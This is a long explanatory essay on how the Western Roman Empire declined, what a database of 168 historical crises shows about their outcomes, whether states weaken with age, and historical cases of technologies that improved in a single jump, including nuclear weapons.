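The end of the Western Empire was less sudden than a list of emperors suggests. Italy had its last resident emperor in 476, but nine men had held the western throne since 455, and generals controlled most of them. In *The Fall of Rome*, a dialogue between two Oxford historians (Ward-Perkins and Heather, 2005), Bryan Ward-Perkins gives 476 little weight because the western emperor had lost almost all effective power long before. Peter Heather defends the date because the last attempts to hold a substantial part of the West together failed between 468 and 476.

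Tax revenue and the army shrank over about seventy years. Heather's explanation is that the empire paid professional soldiers out of taxes on farmland, so whenever it lost a province to invaders, it also lost the soldiers that province had paid for. In 444 the emperor Valentinian III introduced a sales tax and admitted in the law that his revenue could not feed and clothe the troops he already had. A year later he cut the taxes of two war-damaged African provinces to an eighth of their former level.

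Common estimates of the city of Rome's population are about a million in the first and second centuries, half a million or more around 400, fewer than 100,000 by about 530, and perhaps 30,000 after the Gothic wars. The city's people had lived largely on African grain, much of it collected as tax, so the city could not stay the same size once the Vandals held Carthage.

Lead pollution gives a much earlier date, since it shows that Roman silver production collapsed about three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne. Roman miners extracted silver from lead ore, and the wind carried lead from their furnaces as far as Greenland. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports the lead levels in an ice core that can be dated to within a year or two. Emissions rose quickly from 17 BC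 and stayed high until the 160s, at nearly four times the level of the Republic's last decades. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, struck in 165, and between 235 and 284 they reached their lowest level since 900 BC. They did not make a major recovery until about 750.

That does not mean the whole economy collapsed in the second century. McConnell and colleagues explain that lead is a better guide to the economy when silver is an important part of the currency. From the late third century the empire relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins, so it could prosper without smelting much silver. Heather cites evidence that the fourth-century economy was vigorous. The ice also overrepresents some mines. Per tonne released, lead from the far north of Spain raised the level in Greenland two to three times as much as lead from the south, and lead from east of the Rhine up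 to five times as much. In AD 9, emissions fell from their first-century peak after Rome lost three legions east of the Rhine and abandoned the mines there.

Peat bogs also preserve lead, and their records show a milder decline. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compares the proportions of lead isotopes, which differ between ore fields, in 19 European peat records and about 7,000 ore samples. Its index is the average number of ore sources that match a peat sample. The index fell by a third, from about 63 in 50 BC–AD 250 to about 42 in AD 500–1000. But at one bog in the French Massif Central, it rose from close to 100 in Roman times to above 100 in the early Middle Ages. The index doesn't measure how much lead was produced, and it cannot date a sudden fall because each period lasts centuries. Still, it suggests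 that mining declined much less in some districts than in others, and *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* reaches a similar conclusion from a larger set of records.

| Measure | Before | After | Time the fall took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperors in Italy | Nine between 455 and 476 | None from 476 | One deposition, after decades of waning power |
| Western tax and army | A professional army paid from taxes around 400 | No central army or treasury by 476 | About 70 years |
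| People in the city of Rome | Half a million or more around 400 | Perhaps 30,000 in the 550s | About 150 years |
| Pottery and building in Britain | Wheel-made pots, tiled roofs and mortared walls | Handmade pots and timber buildings | One or two generations |
| Pottery and building in Italy | Much the same | Few substantial buildings except churches by the seventh century | About two centuries |
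| Lead in Greenland ice | High until the 160s | Lowest from 235 to 284 | A plunge in the plague years, then a further fall |

### Britain, Italy, North Africa and the East

Britain declined further and faster than the other western provinces. By 407, when a usurper took troops from the island to Gaul, new coins had almost stopped arriving. Within a generation or two, the towns and villas were largely empty and the pottery industry had disappeared. Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization*, argues that the invasions threw the West back to a standard of living typical of prehistoric times. Britain is his clearest case, because it lost coins and wheel-made pots, which some of its people had used even before the Romans came.

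Decline was slower in Italy. Under the Gothic king Theoderic, who ruled from 493 to 526, the Senate still met and Roman officials still collected taxes. Ward-Perkins thinks conditions might have started to improve if the Goths had been left in peace. But the eastern Roman emperor Justinian invaded to restore Roman rule, and his war caused much of the worst damage to Italy.

The Vandals deprived the western state of its best revenue in North Africa without destroying the economy that had produced it. Workshops there kept exporting red tableware around the Mediterranean until the seventh century, though in falling quantities. The East prospered through the fifth century and much of the sixth. Towns in Asia Minor and Greece shrank sharply in the seventh century, during the wars with Persia and the Arabs, while many in Syria and Palestine did well under Arab rule for another century.

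Material conditions and political control often changed at different times. Africa and Syria kept much of their prosperity after changing rulers, whereas Asia Minor lost many of its towns while still under the emperor. Average prosperity across all these regions would decline gradually from 400 to 700, which would hide the sharper fall in Britain.

### Why the East survived

Both halves of the empire faced the Huns and the Goths, and the East also faced Persia, a rival superpower. According to Heather, the Persian frontier tied down roughly a third of the empire's forces after about 300. If outside pressure alone decided which states fell, the East would have been a strong candidate.

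Ward-Perkins attributes the Eastern Empire's survival mainly to geography. Invaders who crossed the Danube could ravage the Balkans, but a narrow strip of sea kept them out of Asia Minor and the rich provinces beyond it. In the West, invaders could march from the Rhine through Gaul to Spain, and the Vandals then crossed to Africa. Heather's fiscal account describes a positive feedback loop in which losing land reduced tax revenue, which left fewer soldiers to prevent further losses. The sea prevented this loop in the East, because the army could lose the Balkans for years while Egypt and Syria kept paying for it.

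Chance also played a part. The expedition of 468 might have recovered the African revenue if the Vandals had not destroyed much of the fleet with fire ships. Heather accepts the role of such events but puts more weight than Ward-Perkins on slow change beyond the frontier. Germanic groups had grown larger and more powerful since the first century, partly in response to Rome, and might eventually have broken through even without the Huns. The two explanations are compatible, since slow change can leave a state more exposed to a shock. The eastern half was also richer, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of wealth, geography and luck.

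The East lost its richest provinces in the seventh century. The state that remained was far smaller than the empire of 400, but it still had an emperor, a capital and a tax system. This intermediate outcome lasted for hundreds of years.

### A violent fall or a transformation

The historian Peter Brown's short book *The World of Late Antiquity CE 150-750* (1971) changed how scholars saw this period. It describes an age of new beginnings in which one Mediterranean world became three societies: Catholic western Europe, Byzantium and the Islamic world. Brown and his followers draw much of their evidence from religion. Christians in these centuries wrote theology and saints' lives, founded monasteries and gave holy men an authority that temples had once held. According to Classics for All, Brown holds that great monasteries were already outflanking the ancient cities before Islam arrived, so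 Islam did not destroy them. He has claimed that one can tell the whole religious and cultural story "without invoking an intervening catastrophe".

Ward-Perkins's best evidence comes from ordinary objects, and Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it* lists some of it. An artificial hill in Rome contains the remains of about 53 million oil jars, and kilns at La Graufesenque in southern France fired 30,000 pots at a time. After the fall, roof tiles and coins disappeared from daily life in much of the West, the population fell to perhaps a half or a quarter of its Roman level, and even cattle became smaller. Writing also declined. In the dialogue, Ward-Perkins contrasts Pompeii, where people covered the walls with signs and graffiti, with western settlements after the empire, none of which relied on writing to the same degree for many centuries.

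Both sets of evidence can be sound, because a bishop could write accomplished Latin in a town that no longer had a potter. *Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise*, a long review of the dispute, notes that scholars who stress decline tend to work on the economy and the West, while defenders of "late antiquity" tend to work on religion, literature and the East. Ward-Perkins noticed that a standard reference work on late antiquity, which Brown co-edited in 1999, barely covers the West after the fifth century, and he takes this as a tacit admission that there was a break in the West.

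The sides do contradict each other on two points. The historian Walter Goffart called the fall of the West "an imaginative experiment that got a little out of hand". He meant that Roman governments settled barbarian groups by agreement and that the new kingdoms grew out of this policy. Rome did make treaties, including one that settled Goths in south-western Gaul in 418. Heather replies that the empire did all it could to resist every group that entered after 376, and that local landowners made terms with the newcomers only once the army could no longer protect them. The sequence of campaigns supports Heather, although a settlement could start in war and still become orderly.

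Scholars also disagree about whether most people's lives got worse. Haldon, Chase and colleagues argue in *Demystifying Collapse* that most people carried on much as before, that change was mostly gradual and regional, and that later readers have relied too much on a few elite writers who lamented the sack of Rome. They reserve "collapse" for a rapid, irreversible loss of a society's identity and assets, and prefer "transformation" for Rome. Their warning about elite writers is fair, but it does not weaken the evidence from peasants' pots and roofs. Some archaeologists reply that people chose to build in wood for social reasons. That might explain one lord's house, but it is harder to believe when tiles, coins and good pottery disappear together.

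Skeletal evidence supports the more optimistic side. The economic historians Nikola Koepke and Jörg Baten found that average heights in Europe rose in the fifth and sixth centuries after stagnating under the empire. With fewer people on the land, each may have had more milk and meat, and many may have paid less tax. Survivors could thus have eaten better even though their pottery was worse, but that would not make up for the deaths and lost births that reduced the population.

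### Tainter's theory of diminishing returns

Joseph Tainter's 1988 book offers a general explanation of such collapses. In his account, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, who all have to be fed and paid. People tend to adopt the cheapest and most effective solutions first, so later additions bring smaller benefits for the same cost. Eventually the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost. The society then has little in reserve for an invasion or a bad harvest, and some of its members do better by breaking away because they no longer have to pay for its complexity.

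Suppose that a state's complexity C brings a total benefit of 20√C and costs 2C. At C = 25, the benefit is 100 and the cost is 50, leaving the largest possible surplus, 50. At C = 100, the benefit has doubled to 200, but the cost is also 200, so the state looks more impressive than ever but has no surplus left to absorb a shock.

Tainter applies this to Rome's finances. Plunder had paid for conquest, but once expansion slowed, the empire had to pay for its garrisons and officials out of each year's harvest. Emperors covered the gap by putting less silver in the denarius, the standard silver coin. It was almost pure under Augustus, but Nero debased it in AD 64, and by the later third century it contained less than 4% silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and taxed farmers more heavily, until many people in the West had little reason to defend the state.

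The silver content of coins may also have fallen because silver was scarce. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) supports Tainter's theory but points out that his 1988 book does not mention the exhaustion of the Spanish mines. The lead in Greenland ice strengthens this objection, because the coinage contained the least silver when lead emissions were lowest. Plague could have reduced the number of miners and taxpayers without any change in the returns on complexity.

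The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Constantine introduced a gold coin in the early fourth century that stayed nearly pure for about 700 years in the East, so the worst debasement ended well before the West fell. The eastern half also had a similar bureaucracy, yet it survived. Tainter has since argued that the East lasted because it simplified its army and administration after the losses of the seventh century. That may explain how it survived the Arabs, but not why it had already outlived the West.

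### Models of a slow rise and a faster fall

Bardi and colleagues turned the theory into a model with four stocks: natural resources, the economy, the bureaucracy and pollution. Each stock feeds the next at a rate that depends on the sizes of both. The economy grows by using up resources, and the bureaucracy grows by drawing on the economy. When resources run short, the economy loses its income while a large bureaucracy is still consuming its capital, so in most runs the economy shrinks faster than it grew. A simpler version without the bureaucracy gives a symmetrical rise and fall in production.

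Resources do not renew in these runs, so decline is certain from the start and only its shape is a finding. Bardi and colleagues also report hysteresis, because cutting the bureaucracy back to an earlier size does not restore the earlier level of production. But the resources have gone by then, so the earlier conditions have not returned, and the result does not require two stable states. They test the model on Rome with a single plot of the state's income in coin against the size of its army. An empire that lost provinces to invaders would also lose income and soldiers, so the plot does not distinguish Tainter's explanation from Heather's.

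Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, model 400 family lines as labourers or administrators. Their formula for output is

E = R(L + C^φ)

where R is the year's resources, never more than 1, L is the number of labourers without an administrator and C the number who have one. With φ at 1.05, labourers under an administrator produce more. Whenever output falls below 1 per head, the society appoints another administrator, who stops producing.

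At first this works. If ten administrators direct all the other 390 people, output in a perfect year is 1.31 per head. With 100 administrators it is just under 1, so even a perfect year falls short. From then on, even without an outside shock, the society appoints a new administrator every year, and each appointment cuts output further until no labourers remain and production ends.

The result changes if people switch roles at random. At a rate of 2% a year, about eight of the 400 people switch annually. When nearly everyone is an administrator, more people therefore return to work than the society can appoint as administrators. The model settles with slightly over half the population in administration and output near 0.5 per head, a poor but lasting intermediate outcome. Total collapse in the basic version therefore depends on the rule that administrators never step down. Schunck and colleagues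 call their approach highly conceptual and do not test it on any historical society.

*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) offers a rival model that leaves out diminishing returns. Factions share resources in proportion to their power, so inequality grows until enough weak factions do better by rebelling. One rebellion then sets off others. The model predicts that a state is least stable when its leaders are strongest, which fits the fifth-century West badly. It also predicts that the factions will reunite nearly as fast as they split, which never happened in western Europe.

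### Why nobody reunited western Europe

The historian Walter Scheidel, in *Escape from Rome* (2019), treats the lack of any comparable later empire in Europe as the most important result of Rome's fall. By his estimate, the empire at its height ruled about four in five Europeans, and no later state came close to that share for long, including those of Justinian, Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon. In China, the Han dynasty ended in 220, but the Jin briefly reunited the country in 280, the Sui did so more lastingly in 589, and the Song, Mongol, Ming and Qing rulers each rebuilt a large empire after later breakdowns. On this view, Europe and China settled into different lasting patterns, with many competing states in Europe and a recurring empire in China.

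Scheidel gives several reasons why China reunited and Europe did not. Northern China bordered the steppe, and the steppe's mounted armies gave Chinese rulers a strong motive to unite and sometimes conquered the whole country. Mountains and seas divide Europe more than they divide China. After Rome fell, western kings lost the power to tax widely and came to depend on landowners who supplied their own soldiers, whereas Chinese rulers kept or rebuilt a central bureaucracy. Scheidel thinks that competition between states later helped Europe grow rich, so lasting disunity was not necessarily a bad outcome.

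The outcome looks discrete partly because the question is whether Europe was reunited, which has only two answers. The share of Europe's people living under its largest state can take any value, and Charlemagne ruled a much larger share than any western king did a century later. The answer also depends on the region studied. By the sixteenth century the Ottomans held the Balkans, Asia Minor, Syria, Egypt and much of the North African coast, so someone who studied only the eastern Mediterranean would conclude that an empire did come back.

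It is also unclear when the outcome became fixed. Justinian came close enough to success in Italy and Africa that the events of 476 alone cannot have fixed it. If each later attempt to rebuild the empire failed for its own reasons, Europe may have stayed divided without being locked into division. Comparing only Europe and China cannot show whether it was locked in. Scheidel also compares the Middle East and South Asia, where large empires returned more often than in Europe but less reliably than in China. With these regions included, the cases look more like points along a range than two separate groups.

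## What 168 recorded crises led to

Rapa Nui, the Pueblo Southwest and the Western Roman Empire are famous partly because people lost so much there, so researchers can't learn from such cases alone how most crises end. They need a larger sample that includes crises with minor consequences.

*All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) compares 168 crises from many regions and several thousand years. It uses the Crisis Database, which is part of Seshat, a databank of facts about past societies. The paper reports that the consequences varied widely and were uncorrelated with one another, and that there was no typical crisis.

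### How the researchers chose and coded the crises

The researchers define a crisis as a period of high social stress and risk of breakdown, when unrest or institutional failure seems to be rising compared with the previous fifty years or so. A period can qualify even if little came of it. According to FJehn's (2024) blog summary, *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?*, the researchers found 250 cases by consulting historians and searching the literature, then dropped those with too little data. The remaining 168 run from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century, and from city states to empires. Recent centuries are overrepresented because more records survive. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted two centuries or more.

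For each crisis, the researchers coded whether each of 21 things happened. Six are reforms, such as a wider right to vote. The other 15 are forms of damage or upheaval:

- **Population:** decline, collapse, epidemic.
- **Elites and rulers:** elites losing their status, extermination of elites, assassination of a ruler, deposition of a ruler.
- **Conflict:** uprising, revolution, successful revolution, civil war, turmoil lasting a century or more.
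- **The state:** fragmentation, loss of the capital, conquest from outside.

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) measures the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 15 such outcomes occurred. France during the Wars of Religion in the late sixteenth century is near the top. It had repeated civil wars, massacres, famine, disease and the assassination of Henry III, and more than three million people died. An Inka succession dispute in the late fifteenth century is near the bottom because it had little effect on anyone outside the ruling families.

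### How often each consequence occurred

Most of the available frequencies are second-hand. FJehn's summary gives two. Others appear in Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), an opinion article that seems to take them from *End Times*, a 2023 book by Peter Turchin, one of the database's creators. The article's figures may describe an earlier, smaller version of the sample, and it treats some consequences as causes, so the figures are only a rough guide.

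| Consequence | Share of crises | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil war | About 50% | FJehn |
| Some kind of collapse | About 5% | FJehn |
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% | Dissident Voice |
| Elites losing their status on a large scale | Nearly two-thirds | Dissident Voice |
| End of the state | 60% | Dissident Voice |
| Population decline | 50% | Dissident Voice |
| Assassination of a ruler | 40% | Dissident Voice |
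| Major epidemic | 30% | Dissident Voice |
| Extermination of elites | One-sixth | Dissident Voice |

States ended in 60% of the crises but collapse occurred in only 5%, because the two codes measure different events. A state ends when a neighbour conquers it or when it breaks into pieces, and most of its people may survive. The only collapse on the list of codes is a collapse of population. The state of Monte Albán in southern Mexico, for example, broke up around the tenth century AD, and 15 to 20 small, often warring polities replaced it. Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, the file of raw codes, notes that the valley's population meanwhile rose to its highest level yet.

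### One peak or two

Frequencies alone cannot show whether crises fall into two groups. A simplified example with 12 yes-or-no consequences shows what would.

Suppose that every consequence has a 40% chance of occurring in any crisis, whatever else happens. The most common number of consequences is then 5, and very few crises have nearly all or none of them. Now suppose instead that half of all crises are mild, with a 10% chance of each consequence, and half are severe, with an 80% chance of each. The most common numbers are then 1 and 10, with few crises in between. In a sample of 168, the expected numbers are roughly these:

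| Consequences per crisis | If all crises are of one kind | If half are mild and half severe |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 14 | 75 |
| 3–4 | 60 | 9 |
| 5–6 | 68 | 2 |
| 7–8 | 24 | 16 |
| 9–12 | 3 | 67 |

Correlations between consequences would distinguish these two worlds, but frequencies hardly would, since each consequence occurs in 40% of crises in one world and 45% in the other. If all crises are of one kind, an epidemic is equally likely with or without a civil war. If some crises are mild and others severe, a civil war is a sign of a severe crisis, so an epidemic becomes more likely too. The correlation between any two consequences would then be about 0.49. Chance rarely produces a correlation above about 0.15 in a sample of 168, so researchers would notice one of 0.49.

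The published results look much more like a single kind of crisis. FJehn describes the distribution of severity as roughly normal, with one peak and a tail on each side, and Hoyer and colleagues found the consequences uncorrelated. The lack of correlation can only be approximate, because some codes overlap by definition. For example, every population collapse is also a population decline. If 5% of crises had a collapse and 50% had a decline, that overlap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.23.

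Two kinds of crisis could still exist without showing up in the sample because, as FJehn points out, minor crises are less likely to enter the historical record. In the two-kinds example, if historians had overlooked every mild crisis, the remaining severe half would have a single peak and uncorrelated consequences. The recorded crises do not look uniformly severe, since several consequences occurred in half of them or fewer, but nobody knows how many near-misses went unrecorded.

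A small group of catastrophes would also be hard to detect from correlations. If 8 of the 168 crises had an 80% chance of each consequence and the rest had a 40% chance, the correlation between any two consequences would be only about 0.03. The database is therefore good evidence against an even split between mild and severe crises, but weaker evidence against a rare, much worse kind of crisis.

### What the codes conceal

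Very different events can also have the same count of consequences. In the Seshat file, the end of the Western Han dynasty in China and the end of the Andean state of Tiwanaku each have three of the 15 consequences marked as present. In China, the regent Wang Mang poisoned the emperor, demoted the imperial family, put down uprisings and took the throne in AD 9. At Tiwanaku, people abandoned the capital and the population collapsed. A week-long riot also counts the same as an uprising that lasted years, because each consequence is coded only as yes or no.

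Historians also know more about the Han case than about Tiwanaku. Chinese writers recorded the Han court in detail, and the researchers could answer yes or no to all 15 questions. For Tiwanaku, they marked nine of the 15 as unknown, so the true total could be from three to 12. Across the first nine entries in the file, 57 of the 135 answers are unknown. Most of those entries are archaeological cases from the Americas, so the share of unknowns is probably lower elsewhere. If the researchers counted an unknown as a no, poorly documented crises would look milder than they were.

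Researchers also use judgement earlier, when they decide when a crisis begins and ends. In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer and colleagues date England's crisis from 1819, when cavalry attacked a crowd demanding political reform at Peterloo in Manchester, to 1838, when the Chartist movement issued its People's Charter, a list of demands for democratic reform. Most of the Chartist campaign came later, including the 1839 Newport rising, in which soldiers killed about twenty people. A later end date would make the case look somewhat more violent.

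### Why a varied record can also be a bleak one

The same research group has described its results in much darker terms when writing for policymakers and financial institutions. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues state that the vast majority of more than 150 cases led to massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or even complete collapse. That seems to contradict the finding that there was no typical crisis.

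The two statements are compatible because a crisis needs only one of the outcomes in the darker statement to count as bad. If four grave consequences each had an independent 40% chance of occurring, 87% of crises would have at least one, fewer than 3% would have all four, and no combination would be typical. Most crises did serious harm, but the kind of harm varied, from a civil war that left a society's borders intact to a loss of independence with few deaths.

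Many crises fall between the Inka dispute and the French wars, with a moderate number of consequences, and most of these had intermediate outcomes for the people who lived through them. The distribution of severity therefore does not support a division between a ruined majority and a few fortunate exceptions, which a reader could easily infer from the darker statement alone.

### Similar shocks, different outcomes

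In the 2024 preprint of *All Crises are Unhappy*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues tested several characteristics that earlier scholars had proposed, including the size of a society's territory and administration, its religion and how recently it existed. None of them predicted much about a crisis's consequences. FJehn adds that crises were slightly less severe where most people followed a major world religion, and that severity had not declined over time.

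The consequences could depend on things that those broad characteristics leave out, such as the size of the shock or a ruler's decisions in a particular year, so chance did not necessarily decide the outcomes.

Environmental shocks had equally varied results. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) compares societies that faced the same climate. The Phoenician cities and New Kingdom Egypt survived the upheaval at the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, which destroyed many of their neighbours. During the cold of the seventeenth century, England and France both had serious political conflict in the 1640s and 1650s. Between 1789 and 1870, when the climate was milder, France had several revolutions and England had none.

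An earlier, smaller comparison reached a similar conclusion. *Critical perspectives on historical collapse*, the 2012 overview of a set of journal articles, examined 12 societies under stress. Seven went through severe transformation, while five overcame breakdown by environmental, political or cultural means. Dividing the cases this way produces two groups even if the outcomes did not form two clusters, and the overview describes the outcomes as complex and unpredictable. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the true share of severe transformations could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

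### Four averted crises

The group explains how pressure builds using structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first developed. The theory describes three pressures: living standards fall for most people, the number of people competing for elite positions grows faster than the number of positions, and the state runs short of money and authority. As these pressures mount, a riot, famine or assassination becomes more likely to set off serious unrest.

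The theory does not predict how severe that unrest will be. Hoyer and colleagues compare the pattern to a ginkgo leaf, where the narrow stem represents the similar pressures that lead into crises and the broad fan represents the varied outcomes. They looked closely at four large, expanding states that suffered violent unrest under such pressure but avoided the most severe outcomes: early republican Rome, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II and the United States in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century.

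In Rome the conflict lasted from 494 to 287 BC. Wealthy patrician families held the high offices and much of the best land, while poorer citizens had to fight in the army and could fall into bondage for debt. It began when many of these poorer citizens withdrew to a hill outside the city in protest. Over the next two centuries, the patricians made repeated concessions. They created tribunes to represent ordinary citizens, abolished debt bondage and distributed some land. The conflict ended with a law that gave the popular assemblies the power to legislate.

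Hoyer and colleagues offer three reasons for the concessions. Rome was almost constantly at war and needed willing soldiers, enough of the elite saw that reform served their own interests, and conquest supplied new land to distribute. They acknowledge that the surviving evidence, which is thin, does not clearly show the state's finances or the debates over policy.

Conditions in the two industrial cases differed, but elites made similar concessions. In Britain, Parliament widened the right to vote, regulated labour and abolished slavery in most of the empire. In the United States, the government first sent troops against strikers in Colorado and elsewhere. According to Hoyer and colleagues, President Theodore Roosevelt and wealthy industrialists, including J. P. Morgan and John Rockefeller, then backed safety rules, wage guarantees and collective bargaining. Both governments also expanded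 their capacity to tax and administer, which allowed them to carry out the reforms. The benefits were uneven, and Britain continued to rule many of its colonial subjects harshly.

In fourteenth-century Egypt, the group's contrasting case, floods had ruined much of the food supply and plague was killing large numbers of people, but the Mamluk rulers spent money and labour on monuments to themselves instead of relief. Civil war broke out and the sultan was assassinated. England faced the same plague but gave workers more rights and a larger share of wealth, as FJehn notes in a summary of the preprint.

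The article for policymakers adds that the Mamluk empire collapsed "not long after", but the Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, about 170 years after the plague arrived. The ruling dynasty changed during that time but the state survived, which is an intermediate outcome.

These cases suggest what might help, but they cannot establish that reform prevents disaster. The researchers chose the four because they turned out mildly, and did not compare them with matched cases in which elites made similar reforms and the crisis still worsened. FJehn reports no correlation between the severity of a crisis and the amount of reform across the full database. Reform may still have worked. If it made some crises milder while severe crises forced other governments to reform, the two effects could cancel out.

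Societies that averted one crisis could still fall into another later. Rome had more than a century without major popular unrest, but then a group of senators murdered the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, and a century of intermittent civil war followed. Russia's reforms did not prevent the revolution of 1917, which *Navigating polycrisis* lists among the severe crises. The same society can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on the date chosen for assessing the outcome.

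### Whether states weaken with age

A state may weaken for generations before it ends suddenly. Researchers can look for this weakening across many states using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. For each age, they calculate what share of the states that lasted that long ended soon afterwards. If the risk is the same at every age, a 200-year-old state is no more likely to fall in the next decade than a new one. If the risk rises with age, something is making older states more vulnerable.

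In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, who led the Pueblo study, and several colleagues applied this method to hundreds of premodern states. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then levelled off.

Rising risk does not give a state a fixed lifespan. If, hypothetically, the risk of ending grew from 0.2% a year for a young state to 0.8% for an old one, the young state would have about a 90% chance of lasting another fifty years and the old state about 67%. Even with four times the annual risk, the old state would probably survive that period. If it did fall, the end could take only a few years, even though its vulnerability had grown gradually.

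The levelling off is harder to interpret. States may stop weakening after two centuries, or the fragile ones may end early and leave mostly sturdy ones in the older age groups. In the second case, the average risk could stay level even while every surviving state continued to weaken.

The Crisis Database only weakly supports the idea that states lose resilience as they age. FJehn reports that crises in the second half of a state's life were slightly more severe, but that some states survived major crises and others ended in minor ones. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers measured severity, because a crisis that ends a state always falls in the second half of its life and often adds conquest or fragmentation to the count. The minor crises that ended states are more informative, because a state that has lost resilience can fall to a shock it would once have survived. They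 do not prove that these states had lost resilience, since a young state can also fall to a small but well-aimed coup.

Neither result requires a tipping point, although averaging over hundreds of states would hide any that individual states had crossed.

The measured lifespans also depend on what historians count as one state. Seshat lists the Western Han (202 BC to AD 9) and the Eastern Han (AD 25 to 220) as separate states, each lasting about two centuries. A historian who regards Wang Mang's reign between them as an interruption would record a single state lasting more than four centuries.

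## Technologies that improved in a single step, and nuclear weapons

Records of building heights, ship speeds and explosive strength are far more exact than any measure of a crisis's severity. Researchers can use these records to study how often a technology improves in a single jump, and whether that jump determines what happens afterwards.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, published its *Discontinuous progress investigation* in 2015 and last revised it substantially in 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. The researchers found 63 events that put a trend at least ten years ahead of schedule. Ten of these clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. The other 53 were smaller or stood out less clearly from the earlier trend.

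### How to measure a jump in years

The researchers measure a jump by how many years early it came. They work out how fast the record had been improving, calculate how many years of improvement at that rate the new record represents, and subtract the years that passed since the previous record. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the result is zero. They also judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside it.

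Superconductors provide a simple example. These materials conduct electricity without resistance when they are colder than some critical temperature, and physicists have long searched for ones that work at higher temperatures. The first, mercury, had a critical temperature of 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K. In 1987 physicists found that a ceramic called yttrium barium copper oxide superconducts at up to 93 K. Using the data in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the calculation runs as follows:

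- Earlier rate: (35 − 4.2) ÷ 75 years = 0.41 K a year
- Gain in 1987: 93 − 35 = 58 K
- Years of earlier progress: 58 ÷ 0.41 = about 141
- Size of the jump, after subtracting the one year that passed: about 140 years

The answer depends on assuming that the record temperature had been rising in a straight line. If it had instead been rising by a constant percentage, the earlier rate would be about 2.9% a year, and the same discovery would equal only about 34 years of earlier progress. The temperature rose abruptly under either assumption, but under the second the discovery would not make the list of jumps equal to at least a century of progress.

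The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, shows an even larger difference. It seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, it was about 400 years early. But a hyperbola fits the warships' accelerating growth better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

### What followed the ten jumps

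Katja Grace, one of the researchers, describes the ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). They are the nine in the table and the George Washington Bridge in New York, which had an unusually long span for its time.

| Date | Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Far taller pyramids within about a century, then almost no progress for four thousand years |
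| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | Years of losses, and no larger ship for about forty years |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | The cable failed after about a month |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting service |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 | Little military success |
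| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft stayed ahead of ships |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 | No use in war after August 1945 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 | A standard way to deliver nuclear weapons |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Records rose by 5.7 K a year |

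The last column varies too much for anyone to infer a technology's future from the size of its jump. The *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed for voyages to the Far East, attracted too few passengers and too little cargo, so its owners sold it. It then laid the telegraph cable of 1866. The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry 98 words. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

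Some jumps marked the start of faster progress. Grace counts 15 trends in which the rate of improvement changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. The rate can also change without a clear jump. Western Europe's output of books had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after printing arrived it was doubling every 43 years, but the early data are too noisy to show a definite jump.

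### Where jumps come from

Several of the ten jumps happened because a technology had to pass a threshold before it could compete. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a record-breaking ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Over the next sixteen years aircraft became faster and flew further, without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. The record therefore jumped in one day, although aircraft had gained that speed over many years.

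Ballistic missiles produced a jump for a similar reason. They fly unpowered for most of the way, so a missile must reach a very high speed early on to cross an ocean. Grace argues that someone who had followed the improvement in rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957.

Unusual demand explains other jumps. German engineers built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a small shell and poor accuracy in return for range. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

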